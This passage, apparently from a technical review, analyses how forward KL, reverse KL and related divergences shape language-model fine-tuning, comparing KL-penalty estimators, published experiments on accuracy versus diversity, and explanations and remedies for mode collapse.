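
If q never changes from the base model and the target is a filter, the weight is 1/Z for every text that passes and 0 for every text that fails. Training is then ordinary supervised training on the base model's correct outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a common and simple method, and that it therefore minimises forward KL to the filtered distribution. Compared with DPG, it may discard most of the base model's texts, and training on a fixed collection of correct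 texts allows the model to memorise them.

In distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher, sampling from the target is easy because the target is the teacher. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's responses, which minimises forward KL. On-policy distillation draws responses from the student and weights each by log(teacher's probability/student's probability), which is the reverse-KL pseudo-reward without its constant. Z does not have to be estimated because the teacher's probabilities already sum to one.

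Advocates of on-policy distillation argue that it teaches the student to continue from its own, possibly flawed, beginnings. In their 2026 paper on distribution matching, Huang and colleagues reply that the teacher's predictions may be unreliable on such beginnings. They instead compare the noise in the gradients of on-policy and supervised distillation, starting with the case where student and teacher are identical. Both gradients are then zero on average. Every on-policy update is exactly zero, because the weight on each response is log 1. Supervised updates vary around zero, and with m responses their covariance is F/m, where F is the Fisher information, the covariance of ∇ log π(y) over the student's responses.

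Even if the student already has the correct proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its gradient is noisy, because a batch of 100 teacher responses rarely contains the common answer exactly 60 times. The gradient for that answer's score has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

Huang and colleagues show that the on-policy advantage persists when the models are close but not identical, under some smoothness assumptions, and can reverse when they are far apart. With the drifted model as the student and the tilted distribution as the teacher, the student gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and the log-ratio for that answer is −7.7 at β = 0.1 and −97.7 at β = 0.01. The teacher's responses are nearly the same at both values of β, so the noise in supervised distillation hardly changes.

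Forward-KL DPG with a baseline of 1 also has weights of exactly zero when the model matches the target, so the lemma isn't an argument for reverse KL in particular. In both methods the noise disappears because each weight depends on the difference between model and target, whereas supervised training weights every response equally. A less noisy gradient doesn't guarantee a better final model. The practical suggestion is to start with supervised training if the student is far from the target and switch to training on its own samples later.

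### Estimating the gradient of a KL penalty

Most RLHF code doesn't compute a pseudo-reward from an explicit target. It adds an estimate of the penalty KL(π‖a) to the training objective, and small differences in how it does so can change what the model learns. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimates. With u = a(y)/π(y), they are

k₁ = −log u

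k₃ = u − 1 − log u

Both have the correct average, since u averages to 1 over the model's texts. Developers often prefer k₃ because it is less noisy. But training uses the gradient, and the gradient of an average over the model's own texts has two parts:

∇ Σ π(y) k(y) = Σ π(y) k(y) ∇ log π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇k(y)

The first part arises because changing the parameters changes which texts the model produces, and the second because it changes the estimate for each text. Code that subtracts k from the reward computes only the first part. Code that adds k to the loss computes only the second, because automatic differentiation can't compute gradients through the sampling step.

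The next table shows the effect of the penalty alone on the drifted model under each arrangement, with the average subtracted. A correct penalty should raise the answers that the model produces less often than the base model does and lower the common one.

| Penalty | Wrong (0.5 → 0.1) | Common (0.3 → 0.8) | Less common (0.15 → 0.08) | Rare (0.05 → 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward (correct) | +2.16 | −0.43 | +1.18 | +1.47 |
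| k₁ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k₃ in the reward | −1.84 | +0.20 | +0.31 | −0.03 |
| k₃ in the loss | +4.00 | −0.63 | +0.88 | +1.50 |

With k₁ in the loss, the penalty has no average effect at any β and only adds noise. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems this way, using four values of β between 0.05 and 1. Training became unstable at two of these values for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

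With k₃ in the reward, the penalty pushes the probabilities of some texts away from a. k₃ is positive whenever π differs from a in either direction, and it is especially large for texts the model has nearly stopped producing. Penalising the model each time it writes such a text makes the text even rarer. In the example, the penalty makes the common answer more likely, although it was meant to make it less likely. Shah and colleagues observed training collapse when k₃ was in the reward.

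GRPO puts k₃ in the loss, which gives updates in sensible directions but of the wrong size. The weights are a/π − 1, the forward-KL weights with the base model as the target. For one-token answers, the code therefore penalises KL(a‖π) instead of KL(π‖a), a mix-up that GX-Chen and colleagues noted. For longer texts, the same holds for each token, given the preceding text generated by the model. Training was stable, but in experiments by Shah and colleagues the correct setup produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

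Using k₃ in both places also gives the correct gradient, since the two k₃ rows add up to the first row.

All of this assumes that the texts come from the current model. In large training runs they often come from a slightly older version, and then every term needs an importance weight. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight and derived the correct one for each version of the penalty. They also showed that k₃ corresponds exactly to the unnormalised KL, Σ [π log(π/a) − π + a], which equals the ordinary KL when both sets of probabilities sum to one.

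The correct weight for a whole text is the product of its tokens' ratios, and this product can be very large or very small. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the older version did, the weight is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that practitioners therefore use token-level weights, which are not exact for the KL of whole texts. Zhang and colleagues truncate the weights and report accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than that of DAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. Their method also updates the reference model during training, so the corrected penalty may account for only part of that gain.

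## What the choice of divergence changes in practice

Because real models don't match their target distributions exactly, the choice of divergence affects both how accurate they become and how much variety they keep. Experiments have given conflicting results about which divergence is best.

### Four divergences on thirteen tasks

Go and colleagues made what appears to be the first systematic comparison. They trained models with forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on thirteen tasks. They scored each model on all four divergences wherever these were finite, on how well it met the preference, and on the entropy of its outputs. Most runs started from the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

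In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of the probability φ that a classifier gave the text, and β was 0.1, so the target is proportional to a(y) φ(y)¹⁰. The factor φ(y)¹⁰ is about a thousand times smaller for a text with φ = 0.5 than for one with φ = 1. Reverse KL training produced the highest classifier scores and by far the lowest reverse KL, but its models had low entropy, were far from the base model and did badly on the other three divergences. The other three objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

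Go and colleagues trace this to the pseudo-reward, log(p/π), which can be extremely negative. For a text with φ = 0.01, it includes a term of 10 log 0.01, or about −46. Early in training, such penalties push the model away from large regions of text, and it concentrates on part of what remains.

In the next task, every text had to contain a given word. The words ranged from "amazing", which appears in about one in 1,000 GPT-2 texts, to "Wikileaks", which appears in about eight in a million. Forward KL training did worse than every alternative, even when measured by forward KL. Reverse KL, which can be used only with the tilted version of this target, again gave lower entropy. But the generated sentences did not differ significantly in diversity, so lower entropy doesn't always mean noticeably more repetitive text.

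The remaining tasks produced different winners:

- **Gender balance.** Half of the biographies had to contain more female than male pronouns, and all of them had to contain a science word. Reverse KL came closest, apparently at some cost in entropy, and forward KL did worst.
- **Religious bias.** A classifier scored how favourably texts described Muslims, and the target was the score for Christians. The ratio of the two scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Total variation did poorly because the base model was already close to the target, where its pseudo-reward jumps.
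- **Factual summaries.** A T5 model had to pass the earlier pair of tests, which require at least four names, all found in the source document. Jensen–Shannon got closer to the target than forward KL. The summaries also came to resemble the human-written ones more, although training never used those.

Go and colleagues plotted preference scores against entropy, which measures diversity. Reverse KL and forward KL were at opposite ends, with reverse KL meeting the preference well but producing little diversity, and forward KL producing diverse outputs that met the preference poorly. Jensen–Shannon was always on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other method beat it on both measures at once, and they recommend it as a reasonable default.

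Some of forward KL's high diversity probably reflects slow progress, though. A model that has barely moved from the base model also has high entropy and a low preference score, and forward KL training often ended further from the target on every measure.

### Why forward KL lost on its own measure

Go and colleagues propose that noise is the explanation. Forward KL weights each text by the ratio p/π, which is a product of token ratios and has no upper limit.

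If each token's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, the log-ratio of a text of 100 independent tokens has a standard deviation of 2. If the text's log-ratio is also roughly normal, half of the total weight comes from 2.3% of the texts, and a batch of 100 would miss all of these about 10% of the time. About one text in 740 has a ratio above 55. Jensen–Shannon gives a text with a ratio of 55 a pseudo-reward of only 3.3, so no single text dominates the step.

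Two further experiments test this explanation. In the first, larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did comparatively badly. Either the noise was still too large or something else also contributes to the poor result.

In the second, Go and colleagues used a pretrained model as the target and trained another model with the same architecture to match it. This rules out misspecification, because the trained model can represent the target. Forward KL still lagged behind, so its problem lies at least partly in the training process. Reverse KL lost a lot of entropy at first, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This suggests that reverse KL stayed narrow in the sentiment task partly because of misspecification.

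Go and colleagues tried GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters on the sentiment task. Scores improved with size, but the ranking of the divergences stayed roughly the same. The researchers expect the ranking to hold for larger models too, though the evidence comes from one task and a thirteenfold range of sizes.

### One attempt or 256

Entropy doesn't measure whether the extra variety is useful. Theorem proving is a more direct test, because a model that tries different proofs has more chances of finding one that works. Kruszewski and colleagues tested their α-DPG algorithm in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems and kept 200 others for testing. They trained for 200 steps, using four attempts at each of 128 problems per step.

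They drew 256 proofs for every test problem and reported pass@1 as a measure of precision and pass@256 as a measure of coverage. The baselines included GRPO with and without a KL penalty, three other reinforcement learning algorithms (ReMax, RLOO and GPG), and two methods that aim at diversity. One of these two optimises pass@k directly, and the other gives extra credit to correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability.

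| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
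| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increases pass@1 by about 10 points and lowers coverage by 7 points. Most of the α-DPG models lie on or near the Pareto frontier, so a developer can use α to choose between a model that usually succeeds on the first attempt and one that solves more problems over many attempts.

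The differences in coverage amount to only a few problems, each worth half a point. The base model solved 173 of the 200, α = 0.25 solved 177, and GRPO without a penalty solved 162. GRPO's loss of 11 problems is fairly large, but α = 0.25 gained only four over the base model. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, so rerunning the test could change the count by a few. The results for α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 differ by nine problems, although the two divergences are nearly the same. I would therefore trust the overall trend more than the ranking of neighbouring rows.

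Kruszewski and colleagues also followed individual problems. GRPO and α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy (at least 80% of attempts succeeded), but made others unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier and only three became unsolvable. Since the number of solved problems still rose by four, this model must have solved about seven that the base model had missed.

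The proofs also became less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the entropy of the premises, which are the existing theorems and lemmas that the proofs cite. For a typical problem, the base model's choices were about as varied as a choice among 63 equally likely premises, compared with 48 for α = 0.25 and 13 for GRPO without a penalty. On one problem they examined, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times.

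### How much of this is due to reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost coverage to reverse KL, which they say reinforcement learning minimises. Their results support this less directly than they appear to, because the GRPO run that lost coverage had β = 0 and therefore no KL term. The run with β = 0.1, which in theory does minimise reverse KL to a tilted distribution, had slightly better coverage than the base model.

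Its low pass@1 isn't the fault of its target either. At β = 0.1, tilting would turn a success rate of 1 in 256 into 99%. The penalty seems to have slowed the model's progress toward that target. (If the code used GRPO's usual k₃ term in the loss, the penalty's gradient was really that of KL(a‖π), as the previous section explained, and the run says little about reverse KL.)

None of the models came close to its target. The filtered distribution would always answer correctly on the 173 problems that the base model solved, for a pass@1 of at least 86.5%, while the best model reached 72.2%. The choice of divergence could therefore be affecting the path of training, the point where training would eventually settle, or both. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by starting training at a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high α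 throughout, the path would matter, but if it had equally little variety, the final optimum would be the better explanation.

They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one task and one base model, and that low values of α need clipping. They also note that a model trained for coverage follows its verifier less strictly. This does little harm when Lean checks every proof, but it could matter if the verifier represented a policy about acceptable behaviour.

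### Rehearsing what the base model already knows

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that training with verifiable rewards also causes forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing SQL, a language for querying databases. After training with a reverse-KL penalty or with no penalty, the models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Pass@k often fell below the base model's, and reverse KL did even worse on tasks outside the training domain.

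Their method, DPH-RL, uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon instead:

1. Before training, the base model answers each problem several times. Problems that it nearly always solves form one set and the rest form another.
2. The base model answers each near-perfect problem once more. The problem stays in that set only if this answer is correct.
3. On the harder problems, the model trains on the reward alone, with no penalty.
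4. On the near-perfect problems, it trains only to keep the stored answers likely, using the chosen divergence.

Li and colleagues report that this approach beats GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k and largely prevents forgetting. It also saves computation, because the base model doesn't have to run alongside the new one during training.

With forward KL, step 4 is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so it reduces the forward KL between the filtered distribution and the model on the easy problems. As the model's probability of a stored answer approaches zero, the forward-KL loss on that answer grows without limit, while the Jensen–Shannon loss levels off at about 0.35, which limits how much any one answer can influence training.

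Li and colleagues describe reverse KL as a primary cause of the lost variety, but it can't be the only cause, since their models with no penalty declined as well. Moving from a standard reverse-KL penalty to DPH-RL changes the direction of the divergence, but it also changes which problems the penalty covers and replaces the tuned model's texts with stored, verified answers. A reverse-KL penalty limited to the same easy problems would be a cleaner comparison. Each problem also has only one stored answer, so any variety that training preserves has to come from what the model learns across problems.

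### A case where reverse KL did better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite ranking. GRPO's usual penalty applies to each token separately. Their method, FRPO, penalises each token for its own log-ratio to the base model and for those of all later tokens, because an early token changes which texts can follow and therefore how far the rest of the response departs from the base model.

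To compare the two directions, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and measured pass@16 on six benchmarks. The table shows the results for the k₃ estimator, with and without a baseline subtracted from the penalty.

| Benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL, baseline | Forward KL, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 75.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2% | 22.3% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
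| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 18.9% | 19.9% | 10.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 79.2% | 70.6% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| MinervaMath | 48.0% | 46.4% | 47.8% | 46.9% |

Reverse KL performs best on five of the six benchmarks without a baseline and on four with one. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

However, the table doesn't support a strong conclusion about direction. Adding the baseline lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score by more than 16 points, a larger difference than the gap between the two directions on any benchmark. Unlike a proper baseline, this one depends on the final length of the response, which the current token can influence, so it may also bias the training step. The two AIME tests have 30 problems each, so a 10-point gap on either is three problems.

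The forward-KL runs may also not have penalised forward KL. The simplest estimator of KL(a‖π) is log(a/π), which has the correct average over texts sampled from the base model but averages −KL(π‖a) over texts sampled from the tuned model. For the drifted four-answer model in the previous section, these averages are 0.65 and −0.56, so a penalty computed on the tuned model's texts would reward it for moving away from the base model.

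In their appendix, Yao and colleagues derive forward-KL estimators for texts sampled from the base model, but FRPO trains on texts sampled from the tuned model. Their paper also gives a k₃ formula that is correct for the tuned model's texts. If the experiment used the appendix's estimators instead, it didn't test forward KL. Yao and colleagues report that the choice of estimator mattered most for forward KL, which would fit this explanation.

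### Can the results be reconciled?

The four papers use divergences for different purposes and measure success differently.

| Study | What the divergence compares the model with | Where it applies | Model sizes | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | An explicit target | All outputs | GPT-2, 117M to 1.5B, and T5 | Distance to target, preference score, entropy |
| Kruszewski and colleagues | The filtered distribution | All problems | 7B | Pass@1 and pass@256 |
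| Li and colleagues | The base model, through its correct answers | Problems it nearly always solves | 7B to 32B | Pass@1 and pass@k |
| Yao and colleagues | The base model | All responses | 1.7B for this comparison | Pass@16 |

The results don't strictly contradict one another, because the divergence plays different roles in them. With a filtered target, forward KL trains the model to cover the correct answers, but as a penalty for leaving the base model, it also pushes the model to keep the base model's mistakes. On AIME 2024, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model is right in only 2% of attempts, so nearly all the answers that such a penalty preserves are wrong. DPH-RL avoids this by using forward KL only where the base model is already reliable.

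I doubt that this explains the whole gap. At FRPO's penalty strength of 0.01, the ideal model under a forward-KL penalty on whole responses would give wrong answers a total probability of only about 1%, even on a problem that the base model solves 2% of the time. Protecting mistakes could still slow training before the model gets near that point.

The subject of the task explains little, because Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both trained on mathematics. Difficulty also explains little, because the base model does very badly on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, yet without a baseline, reverse KL was about 10 points ahead on the first and about 7 behind on the second.

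The metric could also explain some of the result, because a reverse-KL penalty could win at pass@16 while losing coverage that only a much larger number of samples would reveal. Suppose a broad model solves each problem in 5% of attempts, while a narrow one solves 70% of the problems in 30% of attempts and never solves the others. At k = 16, the narrow model leads by 70% to 56%. At k = 256, the broad model solves essentially every problem, while the narrow one still solves 70%. In the Lean experiment, the base model overtook GRPO at about k = 16.

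I think the FRPO result is only weak evidence against forward KL as a way of preserving coverage, because the estimator is doubtful and k is small. It is better evidence that a forward-KL penalty on every response can be a poor choice when a developer will draw only a few samples.

None of the four papers tests a model above 32 billion parameters, and results at one size may not carry over to another. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues test GRPO with its usual k₃ loss term, whose per-token gradient is that of a forward-KL penalty. Compared with no penalty, this term raised pass@16 on all six benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model but lowered it on all six for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised pass@16 on three benchmarks and lowered it on the other three.

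## Why tuned models concentrate on a few answers

After GRPO training without a penalty, the Lean prover solved 11 fewer test problems than its base model. Li and colleagues' models could no longer solve about 15% of the problems they had solved before training. Researchers have blamed such losses on the reverse KL divergence, targets that are already narrow, models that can't represent their targets, and random errors that build up during training.

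A fall in entropy is only weak evidence of such a loss. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into parts, where ρ is the success rate, H⁺ is the entropy of the correct answers alone and H⁻ is the entropy of the wrong answers alone:

H(π) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + ρ H⁺ + (1 − ρ) H⁻

In their experiments, H⁻ was usually several times as large as H⁺. If H⁺ is 20 and H⁻ is 60, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% lowers the total entropy from 52.5 to 28.5, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. H⁺ and pass@k at large k therefore measure lost variety better than total entropy does.

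### Reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues blame reverse KL because it is mode-seeking, meaning it favours models that concentrate on a few high-probability regions of the target and neglect the rest. A small example shows when this happens. Suppose every text has two letters, only AA and BB pass the verifier, and the target gives each a probability of 0.5. The model must choose each letter without seeing the other.

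- Under reverse KL, any model that sometimes writes AB or BA has an infinite divergence. The best model always writes AA, or always writes BB, and its divergence is log 2.
- Under forward KL, the best model chooses each letter with a fair coin. Its divergence is also log 2. It produces both AA and BB, but half of its texts fail.

If the model's choice of second letter could depend on the first, the model could match the target exactly, which would minimize both divergences. Reverse KL therefore makes the best reachable model narrow only when no reachable model can match the target exactly.

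The value of β can also affect how training proceeds. In the gradient of the reverse KL to a tilted distribution, the reward is multiplied by 1/β, and Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this term dominates when β is small. Take the drifted model from earlier, which gives 0.1 to the wrong answer and 0.8, 0.08 and 0.02 to the three correct ones. At β = 0.1, the training signal is 7 to 9 higher for correct answers than for the wrong one, but only 1.9 higher for the rare correct answer than for the common one. At β = 0.01, the gap between correct and wrong grows to more than 97, while the gap between rare and common is still 1.9. Training then mostly makes the model correct and does less to restore the proportions among correct answers.

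*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes this concentration to reverse KL, and describes models that keep reinforcing the first high-reward solution they find. This explanation concerns how training proceeds, since a reverse-KL minimum doesn't depend on which solution the model found first.

### Targets that are already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model can lose variety by matching its target correctly. For two answers, the tilted distribution gives

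log( p(y₁)/p(y₂) ) = log( a(y₁)/a(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one by e^10, or about 22,000. If a reward model scores one good essay at 0.9 and another at 0.8, the target distribution nearly excludes the second unless the base model strongly favoured it. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus has the same problem, because it also makes probability ratios grow exponentially with reward differences.

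Answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, at any β, so tuning with a verifier doesn't add variety among correct answers. With a pass-or-fail reward, the target doesn't explain why models forget solutions, because tilting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β)/Z, which is greater than 1 if the base model sometimes fails. A model that matched this target would therefore have at least the base model's pass@k on every problem and at every k. The models that Li and colleagues trained with a reverse-KL penalty still stopped solving some problems that the base model could solve, so they must not have matched their target. With graded rewards, the target itself can give good answers almost no probability.

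### Changing the rewards to even out the target

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. By the formula above, two answers have equal probability under the target when

r(y₁) + β log a(y₁) = r(y₂) + β log a(y₂)

MARA picks one good answer z that the base model finds likely, called the anchor. It then changes the reward of every other good answer y so that this condition holds:

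new reward = r(z) + β log( a(z)/a(y) )

The rewards of all other answers stay the same. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the common correct answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the less common one gets 1.35 and the rare one 1.90. The target then gives each correct answer a probability of 0.31 and the wrong answer 0.07, so validity also rises, from 0.88 to 0.93.

At β = 0.01, an answer that is 500 million times less likely than the anchor under the base model needs a bonus of only 0.2.

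For good answers, subtracting the usual KL penalty, β log(π(y)/a(y)), from MARA's new reward cancels the base model's probability a(y) and leaves a constant minus β log π(y). During training, MARA therefore acts as an entropy bonus among good answers, while the ordinary KL penalty still applies to all others. A general entropy bonus would also spread probability over bad texts.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without verifiable answers, and on a chemical language model that designs molecules. They report more diverse outputs with no loss of quality. MARA worked with either direction of KL penalty, although neither penalty preserved diversity without it.

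The even split is among texts rather than ideas, so ten rewordings of one proof get ten shares. MARA also depends heavily on the definition of a good answer. If a verifier checks only the final number, nonsensical reasoning that ends in the right number gets the same share as a sensible solution, and there are vastly more nonsensical texts. The bonus has no upper limit as a(y) approaches zero, so if infinitely many texts pass, Z is infinite and the target doesn't exist. A length limit removes that formal problem. In practice, training can reward only texts that the model samples. This probably keeps most of the nonsense out, but it also means that MARA can't help a solution the model never samples.

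### Models that can't represent the target

Dymetman (2026) argues that misspecification makes a small β dangerous. As β shrinks, any advantage in validity eventually outweighs any difference in KL divergence from the base model.

He illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model nearly matches the filtered distribution, with a total variation distance of 0.07, but only 93% of its outputs are valid. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Its distance from the filtered distribution is 0.54, but 98% of its outputs are valid. His numbers imply that the second model scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

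A model that matched the filtered distribution would beat both, but narrow models are much easier to reach. A language model can memorise one correct text just by favouring one token at each step, while matching the filtered distribution requires the right proportions at every point where correct texts diverge. Dymetman cites proofs that, even for some simple verifiers, no model that writes one token at a time can match that distribution.

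One experiment uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The base model conditions each token on all the earlier ones and produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The tuned model is a bigram model, which conditions each token only on the previous one. It generates the last token without access to the first, so it can't represent the filtered distribution.

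Dymetman trained the bigram model by gradient ascent on the penalised objective at various values of β. He computed every gradient exactly by listing all 27 sequences, so there was no sampling noise.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
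| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β falls, validity approaches 1 and entropy drops from about 3.1, close to the base model's, to 0.04, which is below the filtered distribution's entropy of about 2.0. The results were similar for eight randomly generated base models. At β = 0.02, average validity was 0.996 and average entropy was 0.23.

Other bigram models come much closer to the filtered distribution than the model tuned at small β. The lowest forward KL divergence for a bigram model is about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the tuned model. The lowest total variation distance that Dymetman found is about 0.37, compared with 0.67.

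A developer who wants correct answers from a single attempt might still prefer the collapsed model, even though these models are closer to the filtered distribution. The best model by forward KL is valid only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. The model chosen by total variation must be valid at least 63% of the time, because its total variation distance from the filtered distribution can't be smaller than its share of invalid outputs.

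### Collapse in models that can represent the target

Misspecification doesn't fully explain the collapse to 000. A bigram model that is always valid can still produce three different sequences. In such a model, each middle token always leads to one particular last token, and the first token must match that last token. This leaves one valid sequence per middle token, such as 000, 111 and 222. Producing these three in the base model's proportions is as valid as producing 000 alone and has a lower KL penalty, so it scores higher at every β. The bigram restriction therefore explains why a fully valid model must lose six of the nine valid sequences, but not why the tuned model lost two more. Gradient ascent must have missed the best bigram model. If the base model assigns the three sequences about equal probability, producing all three raises the objective by only about 0.01 at β = 0.01 compared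 with producing 000 alone, so the objective only weakly favors recovering the other two.

Dymetman also reports a collapse without misspecification. When he let the tuned model condition on both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered distribution, but training from the base model at small β still ended near a single sequence. Starting instead from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The outcome therefore depends on the training path, which he attributes to the strong push toward validity in the early steps.

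The four-answer example shows how such a push can narrow a model. Suppose each answer has its own trainable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, the gradient for a correct answer's score is π(y)(1 − ρ). At the start, the common answer's score rises six times as fast as the rare one's because the model produces it six times as often. If training follows the exact gradient until 99% of answers are correct, the split among the correct answers changes from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 89%, 9% and 2%. With further training, the common answer's share approaches 100%.

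This differs from the ideal update that Huang and colleagues describe, which raises the scores of all correct answers equally and preserves their proportions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome to prevent this kind of collapse.

### Noise that accumulates

Huang and colleagues show that a model can lose variety even when every answer has the same reward. They study iterative self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on all of them. The average update is zero because the model is trained to match its own distribution. But each individual update changes the model at random, and the next samples come from the changed model, so later training doesn't correct the change.

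Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and a random update raises one to 0.6 and lowers the other to 0.4, with either answer equally likely to rise. Each answer's average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever one rises. From there, another random change of 0.1, equally likely in either direction, lowers the average entropy to 0.652.

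The general theorem says that expected entropy falls at each step if entropy is concave in the model's parameters along every possible update. Concave means that the curve bends downward, so that random movement in both directions lowers the average. The expected fall is at least

c η² F / (2m)

where η is the learning rate, m is the number of samples, F is the total Fisher information and c measures how strongly the entropy curve bends. Halving the learning rate cuts this minimum by a factor of four, while doubling the number of samples only halves it.

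The theorem requires entropy to be concave in the parameters, which is a real restriction because entropy is guaranteed to be concave only in the probabilities. When the probabilities of two answers depend on one softmax score, the condition holds only until one answer reaches a probability of about 82%. Beyond that, a small random update raises the expected entropy of the next step. The theorem therefore covers the start of a collapse better than its final stage. Huang and colleagues assume the condition and don't show that it holds for large networks.

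One test of the idea gave every answer a reward of −1. The theorem still predicts that entropy will fall, because the average update is zero. This holds even though training lowers the probability of whatever the model samples, which might be expected to make the model more varied because common answers appear most often. In experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on grade-school mathematics problems, entropy declined over the long run. Most steps could raise it a little, but occasional large drops outweighed them.

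Baselines provide a test closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, because they change only the noise in an update. Huang and colleagues found that entropy fell less with baselines, even though the models eventually reached similar training rewards. If only the target or the divergence mattered, baselines should make little difference. Baselines also prevented entropy collapse in a 360-million-parameter model, but that test used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, so removing noise also changed the effective step size. All of these experiments used a single random seed, which is a weakness when testing a theory about random drift.

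### Penalising drift among correct answers only

An ordinary KL penalty counteracts drift, but it pulls the model back toward the base model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues instead propose conditional KL regularisation (CKL). It penalises KL(π⁺‖p), where π⁺ is the tuned model restricted to its correct answers and p is the filtered distribution.

For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses and find the correct ones.
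2. Compute log(π(y)/a(y)) for each correct response.
3. Subtract the average of these values over the correct responses.
4. Multiply the result by β and subtract it from that response's reward.

CKL applies no penalty to wrong responses. For the drifted four-answer model, it changes the rewards of the common, less common and rare correct answers by −0.19β, +1.42β and +1.71β. An ordinary KL penalty, with its average subtracted, changes these rewards by similar amounts but also raises the wrong answer's reward by 2.16β.

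CKL also has a different optimum. The objective is now ρ − β KL(π⁺‖p), and a model can raise its success rate without changing the proportions of its correct answers. The filtered distribution therefore maximises the objective at any β above zero. In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, the ideal model is always correct under CKL but only 88% correct under the ordinary penalty. (Real models share parameters between answers, so the two parts of the objective can still interfere.)

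Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on the MATH dataset using GRPO with each kind of penalty. CKL with a strength of 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a strength of 0.3, and it consistently reached higher accuracy over up to 20 passes through the data. Models trained without a penalty were more accurate on problems similar to the training set but collapsed severely on Apex 2025, a harder set. CKL did better than ordinary KL of similar strength across the benchmarks they tested.

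CKL has no effect unless a group contains at least two correct responses. Huang and colleagues report using four samples per prompt in these comparisons. At a success rate of 10%, only about 5% of such groups have two or more correct responses, so CKL does little to preserve rare solutions on hard problems, where they are easiest to lose.

### Collapse of whole strategies

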